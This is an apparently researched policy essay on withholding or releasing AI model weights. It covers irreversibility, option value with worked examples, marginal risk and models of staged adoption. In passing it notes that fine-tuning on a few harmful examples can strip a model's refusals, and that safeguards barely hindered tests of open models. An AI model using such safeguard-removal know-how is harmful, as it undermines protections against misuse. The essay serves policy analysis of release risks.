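# Irreversibility and option value in the case for withholding model weights

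## Model weights, release and the argument for waiting

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a set of files that can be copied like any others. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Some developers publish the files for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. Others withhold them, and most of these developers offer hosted access instead, which lets customers use the model on the provider's computers.

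A developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but cannot take them back once they are published. Some people therefore argue that a developer who is unsure how much harm a model could do should wait and find out more. Critics reply that somebody else will soon publish an equivalent model, so waiting gains a little time but has real drawbacks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, notes that many people call downloadable models "open source", although most releases leave out the training data and code. This omission matters little for irreversibility, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

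### What a download gives that hosted access does not

A provider that hosts a model can read users' requests and the model's answers, refuse some requests, replace the model with a newer one or close a user's account. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, list what people gain by running a model on their own hardware: sensitive data stays with them, the same version remains available for as long as they want it, and they can retrain it without restriction. A malicious user gains all of this too, and the provider cannot monitor what they do with the model.

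Retraining matters most for safety because fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, can remove a model's learned refusals of harmful requests. A small number of harmful examples is enough, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and the model itself can generate them on request. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights. Some providers of hosted models sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can also use to override safeguards. The provider can shut that service down, but a developer cannot stop people from fine-tuning weights they have already downloaded.

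Anyone who has a model's weights still needs hardware to run them. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting machines is often easier. Smaller models trained on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, can run on a personal computer. High hardware costs also protect less than they seem to. As Tse and colleagues observe, one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish the result, which people without that skill can then download.

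### The range of choices

Between complete secrecy and free download lie several intermediate arrangements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places them on a scale, and the steps that matter for reversibility are these:

| Form of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Open the model later, in any form |
| Hosted, through an app | Type requests and read answers | Monitor, change or end the use |
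| Hosted, through a programming interface | Build the model into other software | Monitor, change or end the use |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Adapt the model through the provider's service | Monitor, change or end the use |
| Open-weight release | Run, alter, copy and pass on the model | Offer updates, which users may ignore |

A developer can also move along this scale over time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats the staged rollout of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. Z.AI also staged the release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider hosted access followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

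Anthropic has widened access in stages but kept the weights private. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) began in April 2026 by giving eleven partners, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. In October the company opened its cyber capabilities to other qualifying security professionals, in three tiers. Anthropic can still narrow or close any of these tiers, a power Z.AI gave up over GLM-5.3 when it released that model's weights.

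### The argument in five premises

Written out, the case for waiting runs as follows.

1. A developer cannot undo an open-weight release.
2. A developer can undo a decision to withhold.
3. Information that bears on the decision will arrive during the wait.
4. That information could change the decision.
5. Waiting costs less than the information is worth.

If all five hold, a developer who is unsure should withhold the weights for now. This argument supports only a delay, and the developer could still publish everything in the end.

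Hardly anyone disputes that releasing model weights is permanent. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" once weights are out. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the main recent manifesto for openness, acknowledges that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

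Withholding model weights is only partly reversible. A developer can publish them later, but cannot undo the months a hospital or university spent without the model. Theft can also take away the developer's option to keep withholding the weights. The first step in judging a release is therefore to list the permanent effects of both releasing and withholding.

Whether waiting produces useful information depends on what the developer does with the time. Evaluators can try to tamper with the model and measure what they extract, and hosted use can reveal attempts at misuse. If nobody runs tests or fixes flaws, the developer may learn very little from a year's delay. The information also has value only if some possible finding would change the decision. A developer who would publish the weights whatever the tests showed, or who would never publish them, gains nothing by waiting for the results.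 Planning the delay tests both conditions, because the planner has to specify which questions it should answer, by when, and what the developer would do in response to each answer.

The last premise compares two quantities, and most of the disagreement is about their size. Economists use the term option value for the extra worth of being able to decide later, with more information, instead of now. Once calculated, this value needs to be adjusted for the chance that other developers publish an equivalent model during the wait, and for whom the wait holds back.

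Tse and colleagues apply a version of this reasoning in their release procedure. When a model crosses one of their red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks, the developer suspends the release pending re-evaluation. The procedure has no equivalent step if the developer discovers the problem after publication. Other people then have to limit the damage, for instance by strengthening defences.

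### Two recent statements

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against releasing model weights on national security grounds. They compare weights to a written recipe for a biological weapon. Once the recipe is public, it is "irreversibly proliferated", and anyone can exploit it indefinitely. They do not think a company can realistically keep its weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services. But they argue that publishing the weights of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, because publication reaches terrorists, who are much more likely to use such weapons. They propose an international agreement that would prohibit releasing models as capable as an expert virologist.

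That goes further than the argument for waiting. Hendrycks and colleagues want a standing ban above a certain level of capability, so for a model clearly above that level there is no release decision to postpone. The five premises apply to the more common and more awkward case of a developer who does not know whether the model is above such a level, or how much harm would follow if it were.

The opposing case has wide support in the industry. Microsoft reports that more than 270 companies and organisations signed the July 2026 letter, including OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its leading models private. The signatories concede that release is permanent but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can study and adapt. Closed models can also fail or be breached in ways that outsiders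 cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. These arguments bear on the fifth premise. If the signatories are right, each month of withholding leaves defenders weaker and customers more dependent, and the developer has to count both effects as drawbacks of waiting.

AI Frontiers' guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that restrictions on a general-purpose technology need evidence that meets a minimum standard of confidence, and that low-confidence estimates of catastrophe do not meet it. The argument for waiting treats uncertainty as a reason to delay, because uncertainty is what makes later information valuable. The two positions are closer in practice. The commentary would accept, if necessary, a requirement that developers obtain outside evaluations before release and document their reasons for going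 ahead, which is already a short wait for information. They still differ on how long the wait may last and who must prove what before it ends.

### Marginal risk and the replication objection

Both camps need a measure of how much harm a given release would cause. The usual one is marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a new model only offers what people can already get easily elsewhere, its marginal risk is small, however alarming its abilities look in isolation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one.

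The main objection to waiting is that marginal risk falls as other developers catch up. Suppose a developer withholds a model that is well ahead of anything public. The marginal risk of releasing it today is high. But other developers are working towards the same abilities, and some of them publish their weights. Once one of them releases a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same use, the capability is public whatever the first developer decides. The first developer kept its option to release, but somebody else was always going to make the capability public, so withholding only postponed the harm and left legitimate users without the model in the meantime.

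Commey takes the objection further, arguing that withholding weights may delay defenders for longer than the attackers it was meant to stop. A state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign release. A volunteer who maintains widely used software usually has none of these options. If withholding does delay defenders for longer, it is worse than useless against capable adversaries, and more time for study would not fix that.

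Companies that withhold models largely accept that similar capabilities will soon spread anyway. When Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about six months, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, to somewhat under a year.

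Even in this form, the objection does not show that the developer should publish. Delay can reduce the harm if people use the time to prepare, as Anthropic's partners did when they searched their own systems for flaws. Commey also does not conclude that release is better. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find a substitute, gain almost the full capability from a release, and that alone can outweigh what defenders gain. Whether a public model is a good enough substitute also depends on the task. It may match the withheld model at finding security flaws but, unlike the original, be unable to carry out an intrusion on its own.

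The objection also depends on treating other developers' releases as fixed, when they are partly decisions of the same kind. If each developer assumes that an equivalent model is coming anyway, each will conclude that its own release adds little, and an equivalent will arrive sooner because they all reasoned this way.

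## Listing what release and withholding each make permanent

Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over them. The damage that follows may or may not be permanent, and withholding the weights can also cause lasting damage.

### The controls a developer gives up

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the controls a host has over a model, including the ability to improve safeguards or withdraw the model, as "lost permanently" after an open-weight release.

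Monitoring matters most, because the other controls depend on it. A host that sees requests can spot a pattern of abuse and trace it to an account, but a developer can't see what happens on a private machine. A host can also mark AI-generated text and images so that others can recognise them, though, as Tse and colleagues point out, people who run the weights themselves can leave those marks out. Developers can still look for indirect signs, such as modified versions of the model posted publicly or similar abuse on hosted systems. These signs can reveal a type of misuse without identifying the users behind it.

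After release, the developer also cannot ban users, since a person with a copy of the weights has no account to close. Careless users may never install a corrected version, and malicious users have good reason to keep the old one. If hundreds of products rely on the same weights, they share the same flaws, and the developer cannot fix every product at once, as it could if it hosted the model.

Losing the power to withdraw a model matters most when tests leave the danger unclear. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could have restricted the model if later evidence had confirmed the danger. A developer who had published the weights on the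 same evidence would have had no way to withdraw them.

After a release, the only protections left are the ones the developer built into the weights, and users can remove many of those. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They regard filtering hazardous material out of the training data as an incomplete defence but one of the most durable, because users cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. The developer has to filter the data before training, so delaying the release of a finished model helps here only if the developer uses the time to retrain it.

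### Licences and takedowns

A licence can replace some of the lost controls, but only over users whom the developer can find and sue. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, after offering hosted access earlier that month. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that the licence applies an extra condition to companies that sell access to hosted models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. They must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. Companies of that size are identifiable and have customers and money to lose, whereas a criminal group that runs the model on its own machines can ignore the licence.

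Even users who would respect a licence may never see it. According to Tse and colleagues, the original restrictions on use do not reliably carry over when people modify a model and upload the result.

A takedown removes a download page but not the copies people have already made. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. A court could order companies like these to stop, but it would have no list of everyone else who had downloaded the files.

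### Permanent copies, permanent advantage and permanent harm

People who call a release irreversible may mean that the copies are permanent, that the advantage they give an attacker is permanent, or that the resulting harm is. One of these can be true without the others. For example, copies of GPT-2's weights are still in circulation and nobody could collect them all, but they are of little use to an attacker who can download a much better model.

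An attacker's advantage is whatever the attacker can do with the model and could not do without it. This advantage can shrink because another developer publishes an equally capable model, in which case the original release no longer makes a difference but the attacker is as dangerous as before. It can also shrink because defences improve, which makes the attacker less dangerous.

Harm can be permanent even if the advantage lasted only a week. A criminal who steals medical records on Monday still has them after the hospital fixes the flaw on Tuesday.

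AISI tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. It estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Its run cost an estimated $46, against about $85 for the Anthropic model. Safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of open models. The network had no active defenders, so the result probably overstates what GLM-5.2 could do against a well-run company.

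If a later open-weight model could finish such an attack, the copies of it would be permanent, but the advantage it gave attackers would partly fade, because a flaw is useless against a system whose owner has fixed it. The model could still look for flaws in new software, though, and some old devices never receive updates. How fast the advantage fades would depend on how quickly defenders find and fix flaws. Some of the harm would be reversible, since a company can rebuild its network, though it cannot make leaked secrets private again.

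Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks.

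On this one test, gpt-oss gave a malicious user little beyond what other open-weight models already offered. That reduces OpenAI's share of the responsibility, but the danger remains. Defenders cannot distribute protection against a new pathogen overnight, as they can a software fix. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks on synthetic DNA orders, which would need rules and the cooperation of many suppliers. If somebody released a dangerous pathogen, the deaths would be irreversible and the outbreak might spread out of control. A weapon design is similarly hard to contain, because people who had obtained it would still have it even if every copy of the model disappeared.

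To cause an outbreak, an attacker would need materials, equipment and the skill to use them, not just a model that scores high on a knowledge test. So there is only weak evidence about how likely biological harm is, though the harm would clearly be irreversible. Evidence of capability is better for cyberattacks, but more of the harm they cause can be repaired.

### When a download becomes usable

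Permanent copies do no damage until somebody can run them. Commey says effective access begins when a user has both the model and whatever else they need to use it, and gives Kimi K3 as an example. The model's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters, and Willison put the download at 1.56 terabytes. In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product brand, recommends running the model on linked systems of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Few individuals or small groups own comparable hardware.

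But 64 is a recommendation for efficiency, not a minimum. vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, supported Kimi K3 from the day the weights came out. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives instructions for running the model on eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips. With Nvidia's B200 chips, the minimum is 16.

People without any of these chips could rent access on the same day. Most of the seven providers that Willison found charged the same price as Moonshot, which was $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for input and $15 for output. Renting access restores some control, because the provider can record requests and close accounts. An attacker who wants to avoid that has to run the weights on machines they own or rent directly.

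Several developments are making the hardware limit weaker:

- **Better software.** The vLLM page describes a free add-on that raised Kimi K3's output for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 chips. An outside programmer also sped up part of Moonshot's code on the H100, an older Nvidia chip. The vLLM team tested, refined and adopted the changes within a day.
- **Smaller models.** *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model with 375 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as Kimi K3. It is competitive with some closed models on tasks that involve using tools and carrying out many steps. Its main comparison does not include Kimi K3, so it is not evidence that a model of this size can replace it.
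- **Better hardware.** *HyPAIC* (2026) proposes a personal computer that would use a new kind of flash memory to run models with a trillion parameters.

The hardware limit has already gone for smaller models. Commey notes that the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. People with little hardware may also never need Kimi K3, because later models can be smaller and have similar abilities. Moonshot released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. That was 100 days after the original.

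High hardware requirements can give defenders some extra time after a release. The developer does not control how much time they get and cannot extend it if they need longer.

### What withholding makes permanent

The most obvious permanent loss from withholding is the use people would have made of the model in the meantime. Hosted access prevents much of this loss, but not for everyone. Some research on how models work requires the weights. Some organisations cannot send their data to an outside provider, and some places lack a reliable internet connection. Tse and colleagues also mention speakers of less common languages, whom a commercial provider may not consider worth serving.

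Missed defensive work can be more serious. Suppose the withheld model would have helped the maintainer of a widely used program find a flaw, but an attacker finds it first by other means and steals data. That loss is as permanent as it would be if the attacker had used released weights. A developer who counts such thefts as a harm of release should also count them as a harm of withholding.

Withholding can also make customers dependent on a few providers. A hospital that builds its procedures around a hosted model has to adapt when the provider replaces the model, and the longer the hospital relies on one provider, the more it has to rebuild if it leaves. Commey adds that the provider could suffer a security breach, come under political control or have a failure that affects all its customers at once.

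The last loss is influence over standards, because developers who publish their weights can shape the tools that everybody else uses. To run Kimi K3 efficiently, the vLLM team redesigned how its program stores and reuses earlier work, and models with a similar design now benefit from the change. Moonshot also contributed code to the project. If a developer withholds a model while a rival publishes, shared software may come to suit the rival's design better. Extra engineering work can usually reverse this, since programs like vLLM support many designs and engineers can add another if enough people want it.

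### When a loss is irreversible and not merely costly

Every loss in these lists is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can relive the same months differently. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) makes this point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, using the example of a plan to drill for oil in Alaska. If a government delays the project by five years, people permanently lose the use of that oil during those years. Under such a broad definition, every decision is irreversible, so the word does not help anyone choose.

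Sunstein looks for a narrower meaning of irreversibility. One approach is to ask whether anyone can restore the earlier situation, how much that would cost and how long it would take. The answers lie on a scale, with no sharp line between reversible and irreversible. A company can replace a provider at some expense, but nobody can bring back a person who has died. Sunstein (2018) later adds, in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, that a loss can be irreparable even when a remedy exists, because the remedy is inadequate. Compensation for people whose medical records have leaked is plausibly such a remedy.

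An irreversible loss warrants special precautions only if it is also serious. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but does not call for such precautions. The same goes for publishing a model that cannot do much harm. Its copies are permanent, but that matters only because it prolongs any danger the model poses.

Sunstein distinguishes two reasons for caring about irreversible losses. The first is the loss of option value, which applies directly to the controls a developer gives up on release. The second is that some losses differ in kind from anything people might receive in exchange. Sunstein's main example is the extinction of a species, because people do not value species in the way they value money. Deaths in an epidemic are also losses of this kind. Someone who accepts the second reason may still decide to release the weights, but will not be satisfied with a calculation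 that offsets deaths against higher productivity.

Neither irreversibility nor option value automatically favours withholding. Sunstein warns that a precaution against one irreversible harm can cause another, as when a country replaces some fossil fuels with nuclear power. A rule against any irreversible risk would forbid both publishing the weights, because someone might misuse them, and withholding them, because a defender might need them.

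Most of the losses from withholding model weights stop growing once the developer publishes the weights, but the developer has no similar way to limit the losses from a release. The losses from release are therefore more open-ended, though not necessarily larger.

### A checklist for sorting the losses

American environmental law offers a useful precedent. Before a federal agency goes ahead with a project, it must describe "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" involved, and courts have insisted that it do so before making those commitments. A developer can do the same by writing down the possible losses from release and from withholding, and answering these questions about each one:

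1. What exactly would be permanent: the copies, an attacker's advantage, a user's dependence or the harm to a victim?
2. Who could undo the loss, at what cost and how quickly? Would the people affected accept the result as a real remedy?
3. Would the loss be serious enough to affect the decision even if it were certain to be permanent?
4. When would it begin? For a release, this is when the people in question can run the model, which may be later than the download. For withholding, it is when somebody would have started using the weights.
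5. Who could stop the loss from growing once it had begun?
6. Would a more limited step, such as hosted access for the people most affected, avoid it?

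## Calculating the value of waiting

Deciding whether to publish a model's weights means weighing the permanent losses against the benefits, because most releases would do some good. The usual rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results to get the expected value, and publish if it is positive. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists showed that this rule can give the wrong answer when a decision is irreversible and the person making it could wait.

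### Why a positive expected value is not enough

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Suppose the expected benefits slightly exceed the costs, including the lost use of the park. Building the canal would damage the park's ecology beyond repair, but a government that does not build this year can still build next year. It should therefore build now only if the benefits exceed the costs by enough to justify giving up the option to wait.

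An investor may do best to wait until a project's expected benefits far exceed its cost. McDonald and Siegel calculate this threshold for a project whose expected benefits vary randomly over time. If the benefits have no overall trend, the investor should wait until they reach ε/(ε − 1) times the cost. Here ε is the solution greater than 1 of the equation ½σ²ε(ε − 1) = ρ, where σ² is the yearly variance of the benefits' growth and ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the investor marks down later gains. If σ² and ρ are both 0.02, ε is 2, so the investor should wait until the benefits are double the cost. In this example, a project whose benefits equal its cost has an expected net value of zero if built today, but the right to build it later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

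The idea began in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the prospect of better information strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse. Pindyck (1990) notes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that business investment has the same features, since firms usually cannot recover the money they spend on a project but can delay it.

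Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use partly hypothetical figures to calculate the value of waiting to develop a mountain habitat in Mexico where botanists had found a wild, perennial relative of corn. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and only about $0.8 billion from preserving it. But the chance to learn whether the plant was useful before deciding what to do with the land added $328 million to the value of preserving it for now. Developing at once was worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

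According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for policy analysts, waiting has this extra value only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together. If a developer already knew how much harm a model would do, it could decide today. If it could recall the weights, it could release them and see what happened. And if no information would arrive before the later decision, waiting would leave the developer with the same choice and the same knowledge.

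The result is most secure for all-or-nothing decisions such as publishing a set of weights. Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the conclusions need changing when people can choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the prospect of learning favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised. One exception is people who are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

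### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished a model and believes that it is safe with probability 0.8 and dangerous with probability 0.2. Publishing the weights would be worth +100 to society if the model is safe and −300 if it is dangerous. Never publishing them is worth 0. The expected value of releasing now is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

This is positive, so the usual rule recommends release.

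The developer could instead wait for one period, say six months. Users would go without the model in the meantime, so the developer multiplies all later values by 0.85. Suppose that testers are certain to find out during the wait whether the model is safe. The developer will then release a safe model and withhold a dangerous one, which makes waiting worth

0.85 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0) = 68.

Waiting is worth more than three times as much as releasing now, although the developer gains less from releasing a safe model late. The improvement comes entirely from avoiding the loss of 300.

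Real tests may not give an answer. Let k be the probability that the developer learns the truth during the wait. If nothing turns up, the developer still thinks that release has a positive expected value and goes ahead one period late, which is worth 0.85 × 20 = 17. The value of waiting is then

68k + 17(1 − k) = 17 + 51k.

This exceeds 20 when k is above 3/51, or about 0.06. The calculation follows the rule in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) that one should invest only when deferring would lose more than the expected value of the information. Here deferring loses 3 and the information is worth 51k.

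The same formula applies to a test that detects a dangerous model with probability k and never flags a safe one. False alarms reduce the value of waiting. If a test detects half of all dangerous models but also leads the developer to withhold a tenth of safe ones permanently, waiting is worth 17 + 25.5 − 6.8 = 35.7, which is still more than the value of releasing now.

In this example, release has a positive expected value whenever the probability that the model is safe exceeds 0.75. A test that could only move the developer's estimate from 0.80 to 0.78 or 0.82 would therefore be worth nothing, because the developer would release the model in either case and would do so one period later.

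The threshold of 0.06 depends on the numbers chosen, especially the developer's initial confidence. Even if testers were certain to learn the truth, a developer who was more than about 95% sure the model was safe should release it immediately. If the developer's confidence is between 75% and 95%, the usual rule favors release but the corrected rule favors waiting.

A wider spread of outcomes makes waiting more valuable even if the average stays the same. Suppose a safe model is worth 150 and a dangerous one −500. Releasing immediately is still worth 20, but waiting to find out for certain whether the model is safe is now worth 102. So greater uncertainty about the size of the benefits and harms can be a reason to delay.

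### Two measures of the gain from waiting

Economists measure the gain from waiting in two ways. One is Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, which is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting and learning nothing. In the example, it is 68 − 17 = 51. Both values include the same delay, so the difference comes only from the information.

The other measure comes from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. It compares a developer who can wait with one who must decide now or never. The choice is worth 68 to the first developer and 20 to the second, so the premium, which is the option value of withholding, is 48.

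The two measures differ by 3, the value the developer loses by releasing next period (17) instead of now (20) when it learns nothing by waiting. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes quasi-option value as "the value of learning conditional on preservation", while the Dixit–Pindyck measure is a net value.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck premium were equivalent, but later work showed that they are equal only in special cases. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) illustrates the difference with a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now and, with equal probability, for $100 or $300 from next year on. At an interest rate of 10%, building the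 factory now is worth $600, committing now to build it next year is worth $545, and waiting to see next year's price before deciding is worth $773. The quasi-option value is the gain from waiting rather than committing now to build next year, about $227. The Dixit–Pindyck premium is the gain from waiting rather than building now, $173.

The distinction matters when a developer decides how much to spend on tests. A developer who could release today should pay no more than 48 for the delay and the tests together. If the developer has to wait anyway, for example to finish security work, the tests alone are worth up to 51.

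How far apart the two measures are depends on how confident the developer is at the start:

| Probability that the model is safe | Release now | Wait and learn nothing | Wait and learn the truth | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −20 | 0 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 17 | 68 | 51 | 48 |
| 0.97 | 88 | 74.8 | 82.5 | 7.7 | 0 |

At 0.70, a developer who learned nothing would never release the model, so postponing release loses nothing and the two measures agree. At 0.97, the developer should release now, because information would still be worth 7.7 but the delay would lose 13.2.

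The last case explains part of a dispute in the 1980s. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative even though information cannot have a negative value to someone free to ignore it. At 0.97, for example, waiting is worth 5.5 less than releasing. Fisher and Hanemann added that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that irreversibility rules an action out, only that it lowers the benefits, which people should weigh against the costs as usual.

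### Learning by waiting and learning by releasing

So far the example has assumed that the developer can learn the truth without publishing anything. Freeman's second objection was that sometimes only the development itself provides the information, and Fisher and Hanemann accepted this. Their result holds for what they call independent learning, in which information comes with time or from separate research. If people can learn only by developing, the case for some development is stronger.

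They gave an example of each kind. An oil company that wants to know whether there is oil off the California coast has to drill exploratory wells. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land where they grow. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental decisions resembled the second case, because the main uncertainty was about what development would destroy.

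Even when developing is the only way to learn, how much development is needed still matters. Freeman assumed that even the smallest development would reveal everything. On that assumption a single well is enough, so the argument does not support drilling the whole coast.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies this distinction to AI. He considers a planner who chooses the share x of possible uses that adopt AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the harm is discovered with probability x, so wider adoption makes discovery more likely. He compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers find harm at a fixed rate regardless of adoption.

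If adoption is reversible, learning by doing favours adopting faster, since the planner can stop when harm appears. If adoption is irreversible, the effect of learning by doing depends on what the planner would have done with no prospect of learning. A planner who would have adopted AI everywhere should hold some uses back. One who would have rejected it may want to adopt it in a few places to learn more, provided that favourable results could change the decision. Lab learning never gives the planner a reason to speed up, and it can justify delay when adoption is irreversible.

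Putting the numbers from the worked example into Gans's model shows why publishing weights is a special case. Suppose full adoption brings a gain of 100 in each period if AI is safe and a loss of 300 if it is harmful, and adoption is irreversible. The expected value over both periods is

17 + 20x + 51x(1 − x).

The term 20x is the expected gain from adopting early, and the last term is the value of learning. When a share x of uses is under way, any harm is discovered with probability x, but the discovery protects only the remaining 1 − x. The best choice is to adopt in about 70% of uses at first, which is worth 41.7, compared with 37 for adopting everywhere at once.

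A developer cannot limit a model to 70% of its uses by publishing 70% of its weights. Once the weights are public, anybody can use them for anything, so x is in effect 1 and the learning term is zero. The release may reveal that the model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer withhold any of its uses.

Lessons from a release can still improve other decisions, such as whether to publish the next model or which defences to build, so a developer should add this benefit to the value of releasing now. In the original example, waiting is worth 42.5 if tests have an even chance of revealing the truth, so the lessons from an immediate release would have to be worth more than 22.5 to make releasing now the better choice. Only the benefit of learning them sooner counts towards this figure, because people would learn much the same from a later release.

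### What outside research and staged access can teach

Some of the questions that research on published weights can answer don't require a public release. Testers can use a private copy to find out whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, or how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. Researchers who study how a model works internally need the weights, but a developer could let a selected group work with them on machines it controls.

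A developer that gives access only to selected researchers cannot invite people it has never heard of, some of whom might make useful discoveries. The outside programmer who sped up Kimi K3 on an older chip found the improvement because the code was public. Someone may find a safety flaw in published weights the same way. A larger and more varied group of researchers will probably learn more than a small vetted one, but how much more is an empirical question that the theory doesn't settle.

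How people will use a model is the hardest thing to predict. Gans argues that laboratory studies can identify an AI system's direct effects but may miss how people change their behaviour in response. For example, generative AI might make school assessment harder and discourage students at first, but over time give them new ways to learn. Such effects appear only once many people use the system, so early tests could lead a regulator to delay a useful product.

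Widespread hosted access can reveal many of these effects, but not those caused by attackers who avoid monitored services. An open-weight release is also a poor way to study these attackers, because the developer may learn of the misuse only after the damage is done.

In the worked example, staged access makes waiting more valuable because tests by selected outsiders raise k and hosted access gives customers some of the model's benefits during the delay. Suppose hosting reduces the loss from waiting from 15% to 5% and adds no harm of its own. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × (20 + 60k), or 19 + 57k, which beats immediate release when k is above about 0.02. Even a weak testing programme would therefore justify the delay. If hosting is itself dangerous, the developer has to subtract the expected harm from that value.

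In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (2023), a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, MichaelA suggests a similar step for risky actions in general, which is to pilot a version that has less upside but is safer or easier to reverse. A pilot can also show how reversible the full action would be. Releasing model weights is already known to be irreversible, so a pilot has to provide evidence about benefits and harms.

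### Formal models of AI adoption and release

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. Each sector can switch to the new technology, which makes output grow faster. With some probability, the technology turns out to have many harmful uses (a disaster), and some of the sectors that adopted it then cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that one will not happen. Under weak conditions, adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later.

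In their illustrative calculation, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive and leaves half of the adopting sectors unable to switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

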